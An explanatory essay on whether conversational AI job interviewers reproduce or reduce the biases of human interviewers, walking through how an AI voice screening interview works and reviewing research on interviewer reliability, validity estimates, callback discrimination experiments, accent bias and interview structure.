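# Do conversational AI interviewers reproduce or reduce the biases of human interviewers?

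## How does an AI job interview work, and where can bias enter?

An AI interviewer is a language-model agent that holds a live job interview by voice, video or chat and chooses its own follow-up questions. It usually replaces the recruiter in the first screening conversation, which determines whether an applicant gets a longer interview. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article by the US human-resources association SHRM, reports that adoption is strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where recruiters may have to screen thousands of people for a single campaign.

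Estimates of how many employers use these systems vary widely. Greenhouse, a vendor of hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and 52% said they already use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). That share is probably too high for employers in general, because only 27% of the 1,908 HR professionals SHRM surveyed in December 2025 reported any use of AI in recruiting, including for tasks such as parsing résumés and scheduling. Kohn's *Human touch vs. AI* (2026) cites an earlier Gartner survey, from the third quarter of 2025, in which 9% of 2,901 job candidates had completed an interview with an AI. Fewer than a third of that 9% had known beforehand that an AI would be asking the questions.

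Researchers have documented bias in human interviewers for decades. An AI interviewer could reproduce those biases, reduce them, or add new ones, for example by mishearing an accent that a local recruiter would understand. Following one interview from start to finish makes it easier to see where each of these could happen.

### One applicant, step by step

Suppose someone applies for a customer-service job in a call center. The details come from a recruitment firm in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested the firm's voice agent in a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants.

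The AI agent phones the applicant and says at the start of the call that it is an AI, and that a human recruiter will review the call and make the decision. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. If older applicants, for example, refused more often than others, their share of the applicant pool would fall before anyone had judged an answer.

The applicant stays on the line, and the agent interviews her from a guide of at most 14 topics, the same one the firm's human recruiters use. It first asks about practical matters (where she lives, whether she can commute, which shifts suit her), then about her career goals, work experience and education. It ends by giving details of the job and answering her questions. A full interview takes 10 to 20 minutes.

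Each time the applicant speaks, speech-recognition software matches the audio to phonetic units, then infers the most likely sequence of words. It tends to get more words wrong when the speaker's accent was rare in its training data. If she says "I led the night team" and the software writes "I let the night team," the transcript loses an achievement that it would have kept for an equally able applicant with a more familiar accent. The language model receives only the text, so the error is passed on to it. Some newer voice systems skip transcription and give the model the audio directly, but then the accent itself becomes part of the model's input.

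Next, the language model writes the agent's reply, using the guide, the conversation so far and any instructions the employer supplied about its role and tone. The firm wants follow-ups that fit the applicant's background, such as questions about employment gaps or moves between jobs. Follow-ups are the most useful part of the conversation, but they can also give two equally able applicants different chances to show their ability. One might be asked for an example and give a good one, while the agent moves on from the other because their answer looked complete or came through garbled. Questions about gaps also go mostly to people who have them, a group that includes many parents who stayed home with children.

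Speech synthesis then turns the reply into sound. The software converts the text into phonetic form, sets stress, intonation and pace, and generates the audio. The weak point at this step is timing, because three systems have to finish before the applicant hears anything. Jabarian and Henkel point out that long delays break the flow of a conversation and may make the applicant less comfortable. The agent also has to judge when the applicant has stopped talking, and it is more likely to interrupt people who pause for longer because they stammer or are answering in a second language. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of the interviews, but for bias, that total matters less than whether some groups had more difficulties than others.

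After the call, the applicant takes a 30-minute test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviews the transcript, recording and test results and rates the interview on a three-point scale. The recruiter considers her customer service experience, her spoken English, her salary expectations and the risk that she will soon quit. Because that risk is a prediction, a recruiter who assumes that young mothers leave early can mark one down even if nothing in the transcript supports that assumption.

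At other employers, a model scores the interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment (Zhao and Wei, 2026), warns that an AI interviewer may reward a communication style unrelated to the job. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter check the AI's scores before advancing or rejecting anyone.

### Eliciting and evaluating

An interviewer elicits information from the applicant and evaluates it. Jabarian and Henkel designed their call-center experiment so that the AI did all of the eliciting and human recruiters did all of the evaluating, so their results are evidence about AI as a questioner. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment that compared an AI interview with résumé screening, the AI also gave applicants a pass or a fail.

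Bias in scoring is easier to find than bias in questioning. If a scorer is biased, a second judge can expose the problem by marking the same transcript differently. But if the interviewer never asks an applicant a follow-up question, the transcript lacks the answer they would have given, and even a fair judge will mark the transcript low.

An AI interviewer, in the sense used here, holds the conversation with the applicant. SHRM describes one such product that can ask follow-ups, rephrase a confusing question and switch languages partway through. People also use "AI interview" loosely for software that ranks résumés, which involves no conversation, and for software that scores recorded answers from an asynchronous interview, in which the applicant responds to set questions with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human assessment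 of answers of this kind. According to The Star's *Job interviews enter a strange new world with AI that talks back* (2025), HireVue, a pioneer of the asynchronous format, sold one-way video interviews in the early 2010s, later added automated scoring of language and facial expressions, and dropped the visual part in 2020.

These differences determine which biases are possible. A résumé ranker can react to a name or a college. A system that scores recordings can also react to a voice, but every applicant has answered the same questions. When an AI conducts the conversation, the questions can differ between applicants too. Vendors often bundle these products. Talenteria, one of two platforms in Privacy International's July 2026 investigation *Humanless Resources*, sells both CV screening and AI video interviews. A clean audit of a company's résumé ranker is not evidence that its AI interviewer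 is fair. Zhao and Wei argue that ranking, assessment and interviewing each need their own evidence, and that combining them into one "AI match score" makes it easier to overclaim.

### Reliability, validity and the name test

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same candidate agree. Privacy International tested the reliability of CV scoring by setting up ten identical job listings and applying to each with an identical CV. The scores varied, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

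Validity is the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance. Reliability, the correlation between two ratings of the same applicants, limits validity. If reliability is only 0.5, validity cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, even when the employer measures performance perfectly. A highly reliable model can still be biased, for example by taking a point off every applicant with a certain accent.

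In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the answers are rated on a fixed scale. An AI interviewer that writes its own follow-up questions only partly fits this definition, even when the vendor calls it structured, because two applicants who start from the same guide may end up answering different questions.

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name. They measure the callback gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share invited to the next stage, in percentage points. If 10% of applications under one set of names lead to an invitation and 8% under the other, the gap is two points. The method works well for testing AI scoring, since a researcher can give a model the same transcript under two names. Because no two live conversations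 are the same, the method works poorly for them, and researchers instead randomly assign applicants to a human or an AI interviewer and compare the results.

### Different treatment and unequal selection rates

A correspondence experiment detects different treatment of identical candidates. An employer can also apply one rule to everyone and still select two groups at very different rates. The transcription errors described above would have this effect, because people with one accent would fail more often even though no part of the system uses an applicant's origin.

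US law treats these as two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under the second, an employer can be liable for a neutral policy, as Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a guide from an employment-law firm, explains. The usual first check is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 200 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another:

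40 / 200 = 20%

60 / 200 = 30%

20% / 30% = 0.67

The four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8, such as the 0.67 here, as a sign of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 48 people from the first group instead of 40.

The ratio is a crude measure. With 20 applicants in each group, selecting 4 from one and 6 from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, but chance easily produces a difference of two people. With 200 in each group, chance would produce a gap in selection rates this large only about one time in fifty. Ratios also multiply along a hiring process. If a résumé ranker and then an AI interviewer each have a ratio of 0.85 against the same group, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.72, which fails. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications either. A low ratio can reflect a real difference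 in relevant experience, and a ratio of 1 can hide unequal treatment if the better-qualified group is scored unfairly low.

The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, plans to rescind. According to the National Law Review, the final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Both theories of discrimination remain available under federal and state law, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. The rule's arithmetic will still be useful for comparing interviewers even if the guidelines are rescinded.

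### What "reproduce" and "reduce" would look like

Showing that an AI interviewer reproduces or reduces bias requires comparing it with human interviewers on the same pool of applicants. Suppose human interviewers select the two groups at the 30% and 20% rates above, and the employer sends a random half of its applicants to an AI interviewer instead. If the AI process selects 33% and 22%, more people from both groups get through, but the ratio is still 0.67, so the AI process has reproduced the disparity. If it selects 30% and 27%, the ratio rises to 0.9, and the AI process has reduced the disparity. Random assignment matters because applicants who choose an AI interviewer may differ from those who avoid one.

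A smaller gap between groups is worth having only if the new hires do at least as well on the job as those hired under the old process. Choosing candidates at random would also bring the ratio of the groups' selection rates close to 1, but it would not predict job performance.

Measured bias also depends on which groups the data distinguish. An AI interviewer might close a gap between men and women while opening one between native and non-native speakers, and an employer that records only gender would see only the improvement.

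## How reliable are human interviewers?

Whether an AI interviewer is an improvement depends on how good human interviewers are. Psychologists have reviewed the evidence on job interviews since at least 1949. Interviewers who separately meet the same applicant agree only moderately in their ratings. Those ratings also predict job performance weakly, unless the employer has put work into how interviewers ask questions and score answers.

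### Two interviewers, one applicant

Two interviewers can rate an applicant after sitting on the same panel or after holding separate interviews. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) compared these two arrangements in a meta-analysis of 125 reliability figures from earlier studies, with a total sample of 32,428. On average, ratings correlated at 0.74 between panel members and 0.44 between separate interviewers.

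Three kinds of error explain the difference. Interviewers may judge the same answer differently (conspect error). The applicant may be having a good or a bad day (transient error). What the applicant says also varies from moment to moment, so a question that brings out a good example might not do so an hour later (random response error). Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, so only conspect error can make them disagree. Separate interviewers can disagree because of any of the three, or because they asked different questions.

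A reliability of 0.44 means that about 44% of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between applicants. Of the remaining 56 points, differences in judgment account for about 26 (1 − 0.74), and differences between the conversations account for about 30 (0.74 − 0.44). This split is rough, because the figures for panel and separate interviews come from different sets of studies. It is still useful for thinking about AI, because the 26 points arise in evaluating answers and part of the 30 arises in eliciting them. A perfectly consistent scoring model would remove at most the 26 points. The rest would still depend on which questions the applicant was asked and how the applicant was feeling that day.

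Older claims about interviewer agreement often rest on panels, where several raters sit in the same interview. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) noted in *The Validity of Employment Interviews* that a 1964 review had used such raters to conclude that agreement was satisfactory.

Agreement between interviewers also depends on how structured the interview is. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 111 reliability figures, Conway, Jako and Goodman found that standardizing the questions improved agreement more for separate interviewers than for panels, whose members hear the same questions anyway. They estimated that validity could not exceed 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones.

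### How much averaging helps

These ceilings exist because noise in a rating weakens its correlation with other measures. Suppose an employer could interview each applicant hundreds of times, and the average rating correlated at 0.5 with later performance. A single interview with a reliability of 0.44 would then correlate at only 0.5 × √0.44, or about 0.33.

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when any two of them correlate at r:

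reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two raters correlate at 0.5, the average of three such raters has a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. With the 0.44 for separate interviewers, averaging three interviews gives a reliability of 0.70, and averaging four gives 0.76. In the example above, averaging three interviews would raise the correlation with performance from 0.33 to about 0.42.

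Putting three interviewers on one panel improves reliability much less. Averaging their ratings shrinks the 26 points of disagreement in judgment to about 9, but it does not reduce the 30 points from the conversation, because there was only one conversation. The reliability of the panel's average, measured against another panel on another day, is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.30 + 0.09), or about 0.53. An employer with three interviewers gets a more reliable rating from three short separate interviews than from one long interview with all three.

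The formula holds only if the raters' errors are independent, and they aren't if interviewers discuss an applicant before scoring. Conway and his coauthors found that multiple ratings helped when employers combined them mechanically, for example by averaging, but found no evidence that they helped when people combined them by judgment. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share, such as marking applicants down for the same accent.

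Some evidence suggests that extra interviewers help most where a single interviewer is least reliable. McDaniel and colleagues report that, in a 1988 meta-analysis by Wiesner and Cronshaw, the average correlation between unstructured interviews and job performance was 0.21 with a panel and 0.11 with one interviewer. For structured interviews, the correlations were similar, at 0.33 with a panel and 0.35 with one interviewer.

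### How well interviews predict performance

McDaniel and colleagues pooled 245 validity figures covering 86,311 people and found a validity of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. According to Donsbach's summary in *Personnel Selection*, validity was 0.50 for interviews that asked what applicants would do in a hypothetical situation, 0.39 for interviews about past behavior and job-related information, and 0.29 for psychologists' interviews about personal traits.

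For many years, people usually quoted the validity estimates from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Both came from the McDaniel data, but only from studies in which supervisors had rated performance specifically for research. That left 36 of the 106 results for structured interviews and 9 of the 39 for unstructured ones, and those 9 covered only 531 people.

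The studies themselves had found much lower correlations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, traced how two statistical corrections raised them, and then produced their own estimates:

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation in the studies | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for unreliable performance ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
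| Also corrected for range restriction (Schmidt and Hunter) | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Revised estimate (Sackett and colleagues), adding newer studies | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The first correction, for error in supervisors' performance ratings, is fairly uncontroversial. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6, so even a perfect interview would seem to predict performance imperfectly. Dividing the correlation between interview scores and supervisors' ratings by the square root of 0.60 raises it by 29%. This is right only if supervisors' errors are random. If supervisors underrate a group of employees, an interview that underrates the same group will look more valid than it is.

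### The dispute over range restriction

The second correction started the argument. An employer has performance data only for the people it hired. Suppose a firm rates 200 applicants from 1 to 10 and hires everyone with an 8 or above. The correlation among the hires will be low, because nobody in the data had a 3, even if the 3s would have done badly. To estimate the correlation among all applicants, researchers use the ratio U, which is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of ratings among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the hires. If employers selected directly on the rating, the standard correction is:

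corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

McDaniel and colleagues could calculate U for only 14 of their 245 studies. The average for those 14 was 1.47, and they applied it to all 245. Putting 0.37 and 1.47 into the formula gives the 0.51 that Schmidt and Hunter published.

Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because most studies of hiring methods are concurrent, meaning that researchers test current employees and compare the results with their current performance. The company hired these employees on some other basis, so their interview ratings still vary nearly as much as applicants' ratings would. If the old selection method correlates at 0.5 with the interview and the company hired 30% of applicants, the standard deviation of interview ratings falls only to 0.90 of its original size. It would fall to 0.60 if the company had hired the top half of applicants on the interview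 itself. A ratio of 0.90 gives a U of about 1.11, and the formula then raises 0.37 to only about 0.40.

A newer meta-analysis by Huffcutt and others in 2014 had estimated an even higher validity for structured interviews, 0.70. For the concurrent studies, which made up 74% of the total, it assumed that companies had originally hired only 5% of applicants. Sackett and colleagues found this hard to believe, since the studies with actual data implied a hiring rate of about 50%. They left the concurrent studies uncorrected and got 0.45 for structured and 0.18 for unstructured interviews. Averaging these with the reworked McDaniel figures, weighted by sample size, gave 0.42 and 0.19.

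By these estimates, structured interviews predict job performance better than any other common selection method, just ahead of job knowledge tests (0.40). The estimate for cognitive ability tests, which Schmidt and Hunter had treated as the benchmark, fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

Critics think the revision goes too far. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, object to leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that the new ranking compares some methods that got the correction with others that didn't, so a gap between two methods might come from the correction. They also find it confusing to rank interviews alongside cognitive ability, because an interview is a way of measuring and cognitive ability is one of the things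 it can measure.

The amount of range restriction depends largely on how closely the old selection method resembled the interview under study. If a company hired people with an informal interview and then tested a structured one on them, scores on the two could correlate highly, and the restriction would be larger. Sackett and colleagues accept that this happens but think it is uncommon. It may be more common for interviews than for other methods, because nearly every employer uses them (99% of 852 organizations in a survey that McDaniel and colleagues cite). Sackett and colleagues also describe their estimates as deliberately conservative. When they assumed the most extreme restriction they found plausible and a lower reliability for performance ratings, the estimated validity rose to 0.48 for structured interviews and only 0.22 for unstructured ones. The true figure for structured interviews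 is probably in the 0.40s.

The objection about methods and constructs is stronger, I would say, as a criticism of the ranking than of the interview figures themselves.

The gap between structured and unstructured interviews matters more here than whether interviews rank first or third. A dozen meta-analyses published by 2013 support the existence of that gap.

If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a person whom interviewers rate in the top half has about a 64% chance of being an above-average performer when the validity is 0.42, and a 56% chance when it is 0.19. Random selection would give 50%. Adding interviewers would not bring the weaker kind of interview up to 0.42. With a validity of 0.19 and a reliability of 0.44, three separate interviewers would reach a validity of about 0.24, and a hundred would reach only 0.28.

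Validity also varies a lot between employers. Sackett and colleagues estimate that 90% of structured interviews have a validity above 0.18, while the same cutoff for unstructured interviews is −0.01. So about one unstructured interview process in ten has no predictive value or predicts in the wrong direction. If an employer ranks selection methods by this cautious figure instead of average validity, structured interviews drop from first to fifth.

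The newest interview meta-analysis is Wingate, Bourdage and Steel's *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (2025). Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) reports that it covers more than 30,000 people and that interviews explain 9% of the variation in job performance. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, which lies between the two estimates by Sackett and colleagues, though the article treats it as a sign that interviews don't work.

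### What a script can and can't supply

Researchers have discussed interview structure for more than 30 years (Roulin, Bourdage and Wingate, 2019, *Who Is Conducting "Better" Employment Interviews*). The usual reference is a 1997 review by Campion, Palmer and Campion, which divided structure into 15 components.

Seven concern the content of the interview:

- base the questions on an analysis of the job
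- ask every applicant the same questions
- limit prompts and follow-ups
- use better types of questions, such as hypothetical situations or past behavior
- ask more questions or hold a longer interview
- control what else the interviewer knows, such as test scores
- keep the applicant's own questions until the end

The other eight concern evaluation:

- rate each answer, or use several scales
- use scales with detailed descriptions of good and bad answers
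- take detailed notes
- use several interviewers
- use the same interviewers for all applicants
- don't discuss applicants between interviews
- train the interviewers
- combine the ratings by formula

A script by itself sets the same questions for every applicant, their types and number, and when applicants can ask their own. It also covers the job analysis if its writer did one, but it limits follow-ups only if the interviewer sticks to it. It includes none of the eight evaluation components, so a company can give every interviewer the same script and still let each of them score on instinct.

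An AI interviewer adds more structure by recording everything and giving every applicant the same interviewer, although the model may not score the same answer consistently. The human part of the process can still lack some components of structure. In the Philippine call-center experiment, for example, recruiters could see applicants' test results while they rated the interviews.

An AI interviewer's improvised follow-ups make the interview less structured, but less structure isn't always worse. Huffcutt (1992), in *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, found that more standardization was associated with higher validity up to a point, and lower validity beyond it. Validity was also higher when employers rated applicants on several specified criteria, combined the ratings mechanically, and used the same interviewer or panel for all applicants.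 These are correlations across studies, so they can't show that adopting any one of these practices would improve a particular employer's interviews.

### Confidence without information

Interviewers tend to trust their impressions more than the validity figures justify. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students interviewed other students and predicted their future grades. The interviewers also had useful background information, including past grades. In some interviews, the interviewees secretly followed a rule that made their answers effectively random.

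The interviews made the predictions worse, and Dana and colleagues give two reasons. One is "sensemaking": people can build a coherent story out of almost anything an interviewee says. The other is "dilution," in which irrelevant details draw attention away from information that predicts the outcome. Participants believed in interviews so firmly that they said they would rather have one with random answers than none.

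The participants were students predicting grades, and professional recruiters who know a job well might do better. But in one of the studies, participants who only watched a random interview, instead of conducting it, were still prone to sensemaking. A recruiter who reviews the recording of an AI's interview is in much the same position, so having a machine ask the questions doesn't protect the recruiter from reading too much into the answers.

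### The previous candidate

Ratings also depend on who else the interviewer saw that day. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 one-to-one interviews for a study grant. A candidate got a lower assessment when the other candidates seen by the same evaluator were better. The candidate immediately before had an especially large influence, enough to distort final admission decisions. The program assigned candidates to evaluators and time slots almost at random, so differences in the candidates' own quality can't explain this pattern. Radbruch and Schiprowski think evaluators compare each person with the candidates they remember most easily.

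Contrast effects are easy to miss because panel members see candidates in the same order, so they can all be too harsh on whoever follows an outstanding candidate and still agree with one another. Using the same interviewer for everyone, which Campion and his coauthors recommend, doesn't remove the effect. Averaging the scores of separate interviewers who see the candidates in different orders would remove some of it. A language model that scores each transcript in a fresh session has no previous candidate to compare with, but one that scores a whole batch in a single session does.

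## How much do human interviewers discriminate?

An interviewer can be unreliable without being biased if the errors hurt every group equally. To test for bias, researchers have to separate discrimination from real differences between applicants, and the cleanest way is to invent the applicants. Inventing a résumé is easier than staging an interview, so researchers have run many more experiments on whom employers invite than on the interview itself. In these experiments, employers discriminated at both stages.

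### Who gets a callback

In the best-known callback experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. That works out to callback rates of roughly 10% and 6.7%, a gap of about three percentage points. Better credentials raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones, which widened the gap.

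In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name, and software filled in the other details at random. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an average gap of 2.1 percentage points.

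The figure to compare with an AI system's average racial gap is 2.1 points, though some later papers quote 1.6. Kline and colleagues report 1.6 for other quantities. By one of their methods, it is the standard deviation of the gap across companies (their main method gives 1.9). It is also the racial gap within the baseline group of one regression, which consists of men under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on their résumés. Finally, it is roughly the number of points white applicants lost by listing an LGBTQ club.

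The 2.1-point gap at the large companies is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the newspaper experiment. Much of that difference comes from the base rate, because the large companies contacted a share of applicants nearly three times as large. The newspaper employers would fail the four-fifths rule, with an adverse impact ratio of about 0.67, but the large companies would pass, with a ratio of 0.92. The evidence of discrimination at the large companies is still overwhelming, because the chance of seeing such a gap if names made no difference is below one in 10³². An employer that tests its own hiring on a few hundred applicants could easily miss a gap of this size.

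Discrimination also varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies caused nearly half of the callbacks lost to Black applicants. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero because some companies favored men and others favored women. Companies that made callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than companies that left them to scattered local staff. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how a company organizes recruiting matters. An AI interviewer is an extreme form of centralized recruiting, with the added risk that a bias in the one system would affect every location.

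How much recruiters discriminate also depends on circumstances. Brandon, Holz and colleagues sent nearly 35,000 applications to low-wage employers and found that those with Black names were 3.2 percentage points less likely to get a callback. After states announced minimum wage increases, the gap shrank by about 80%. Over the longer run, however, a meta-analysis of 90 studies with 174,000 applications in six countries found that, with few exceptions, hiring discrimination had changed little since the 1990s, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

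Discrimination also varies by type of job. Nunley, Seals and Wang (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 ads for new college graduates. In management occupations, callbacks were 28% to 43% lower for Black men and some other groups. They explain the pattern with a model in which discrimination grows with discretion, meaning the share of a decision that depends on subjective judgment instead of facts an employer can verify. If they are right, interviews should be prone to discrimination, because they rely so much on judgment.

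### After the callback

Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020), in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, collected all the field experiments on racial or ethnic discrimination that followed applicants as far as a job offer. There were only 12, covering more than 13,000 applications in the United States and Europe. In these experiments, researchers match a majority and a minority actor on age, appearance and demeanor, give them equivalent credentials, and rehearse their answers in mock interviews. Both actors then apply for the same job and, if invited, attend the interview.

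Majority applicants got 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than equally qualified minority applicants. *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026), an essay that quotes the detailed results, gives a plausible range of 68% to 257% for the advantage in offers. Among applicants who got an interview, majority applicants received about 50% more offers, so the interview stage added about as much discrimination as the résumé stage, and the two compounded.

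There were good reasons to expect less discrimination at the interview stage. One common explanation for discrimination is that employers know little about each applicant and rely on beliefs about the group, which economists call statistical discrimination. An interview tells them more about the individual, so they should rely less on those beliefs. The most prejudiced employers should also have dropped out by then, because they would not have invited minority applicants. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, discusses why there might be more discrimination instead. A face or voice is a clearer sign of ethnicity than a name. The person who makes the offer may also be a supervisor who had no part in choosing whom to interview. In an Italian experiment, some employers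 who heard a Moroccan applicant's name or accent on the phone said outright that they would not hire him.

Discrimination in callbacks only weakly predicted later discrimination, with a correlation of 0.21 across the experiments. This makes it hard to judge discrimination in an employer's interviews by sending it fictitious résumés.

Critics have doubted experiments with actors because the actors usually know what the researchers are looking for. Heckman and Siegelman argued in 1993 that minority actors might unintentionally perform in a way that produces the expected result. Quillian and his coauthors checked whether experiments run by advocacy groups, which presumably wanted most to find discrimination, showed a bigger increase in discrimination between callback and job offer. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with 12 studies only a very large difference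 would have been. Using actors could also make discrimination look smaller than it is, because most had no strong accent and wore standard business clothes, whereas many real applicants speak and dress in ways employers associate with a minority group.

The actors had rehearsed similar answers, so much of the gap in offers probably came from how interviewers evaluated them. Interviewers can also affect how well real applicants answer.

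### When the interviewer's manner changes the answers

The classic evidence comes from two experiments by Word, Zanna and Cooper (1974), *The Nonverbal Mediation of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in Interracial Interaction*. In the first, white students at Princeton interviewed Black and white applicants, who were assistants the researchers had trained to behave alike. With the Black applicants, the students sat farther away, stumbled over their words more and ended the interviews about a quarter sooner.

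In the second experiment, trained interviewers treated some white applicants the way the students had treated white applicants, and others the way the students had treated Black applicants. Judges watched recordings and rated the applicants who had been treated more coldly as more nervous and less suitable for the job. All the applicants were white, so the interviewers' manner alone produced the difference.

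A cold manner, like a skipped follow-up question, can therefore make the transcript worse, and hiding names from the scorer can't fix that.

The samples were small, though. The second experiment had about 15 applicants in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which are very large for this kind of research. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, and direct replications are scarce. Students at one university in the 1970s also may not resemble professional recruiters now.

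The best later support comes from a workplace. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied new cashiers in a French grocery chain, who had almost no say in which manager they worked under on a given day. Minority cashiers scanned items more slowly and missed work more often on days when they were scheduled with a manager who scored as more biased on a test of implicit attitudes. The biased managers seem to have simply interacted with them less. Supervising is different from interviewing, but the mechanism is the same, and this study has the real stakes that the Princeton experiments lacked.

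### Accents and shared tastes

A résumé usually doesn't reveal an accent, so an interviewer may be the first person at the company to hear it. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues pooled experiments on accent bias in hiring in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, a meta-analysis first published in 2022. Raters judged candidates with a standard accent as more hirable than candidates with a non-standard one, by 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve and an employer advances 30% of applicants with a standard accent, a gap of this size means it would advance only 16% of the others, an adverse impact ratio of 0.53.

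That figure probably overstates the effect of accent in a real interview. Raters in such experiments often hear a short recording and know little else about the candidate, so the accent stands out. A recruiter who spends 40 minutes with someone has much more to go on. But for some jobs, such as the call-center work in the Philippines, the recruiter is also supposed to judge speech. In those interviews, it's hard to separate a concern that customers won't understand the candidate from a bias against people who sound different.

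Interviewers also favor people who share their tastes. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite US banks, law firms and consulting firms, and observed one firm's recruiting from the inside. More than half of the evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in interviews. By fit they often meant similar hobbies, backgrounds and self-presentation, and many wanted colleagues they would enjoy spending time with.

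Rivera's study doesn't show how many offers this changed, and the firms were unusual because nearly everyone they interviewed already had excellent credentials, which left more room for interviewers' tastes to matter. Still, it describes a bias that a test varying only applicants' names would miss. Two applicants can have the same race, gender and grades, but the one who grew up playing squash will have an easier conversation with a partner who plays squash than the one who grew up working weekends.

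### How much structure removes

Organizational psychologists have instead studied bias by comparing the ratings that real applicants receive. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) summarizes Huffcutt and Roth's 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies. On average, interviewers rated Black applicants 0.25 standard deviations below white applicants and Hispanic applicants 0.26 below. The gaps were smaller in more structured interviews, and smaller again when interviewers asked about past behavior.

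Even gaps this small matter when an employer sets a cutoff. The table assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the employer advances 30% of white applicants.

| Type of interview | Gap in ratings (standard deviations) | Minority applicants who advance | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low structure | 0.32 | 20% | 0.66 |
| High structure | 0.23 | 23% | 0.75 |
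| Hypothetical situations | 0.20 | 23% | 0.78 |
| Past behavior | 0.10 | 27% | 0.89 |

Going from low to high interview structure removed a little over a quarter of the gap, and under these assumptions highly structured interviews would still fail the four-fifths rule. Like the adverse impact ratio, these gaps don't account for qualifications, so they don't measure bias directly.

Levashina and colleagues then ran their own meta-analysis of structured interviews only. In studies published before 1996, interviewers rated minority and female applicants 0.20 standard deviations lower. In later studies the gap was −0.02, effectively zero. This is the most optimistic result in the literature, but three field studies supplied 120,841 of the 121,571 people in the later group, and Levashina and colleagues advise caution.

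Levashina and colleagues suggest that the change may have come from when interviewers rated applicants. The older and newer interviews used about the same number of structural components, but interviewers in the older studies were more likely to rate applicants once, at the end, instead of after each answer. A single rating at the end can reflect the general impression an interviewer has formed by then. Levashina and colleagues looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. They also describe a 2004 experiment by Kutcher and Bragger that fits it. Structuring only the questions reduced bias against overweight applicants, while structuring both the questions and the scoring eliminated it.

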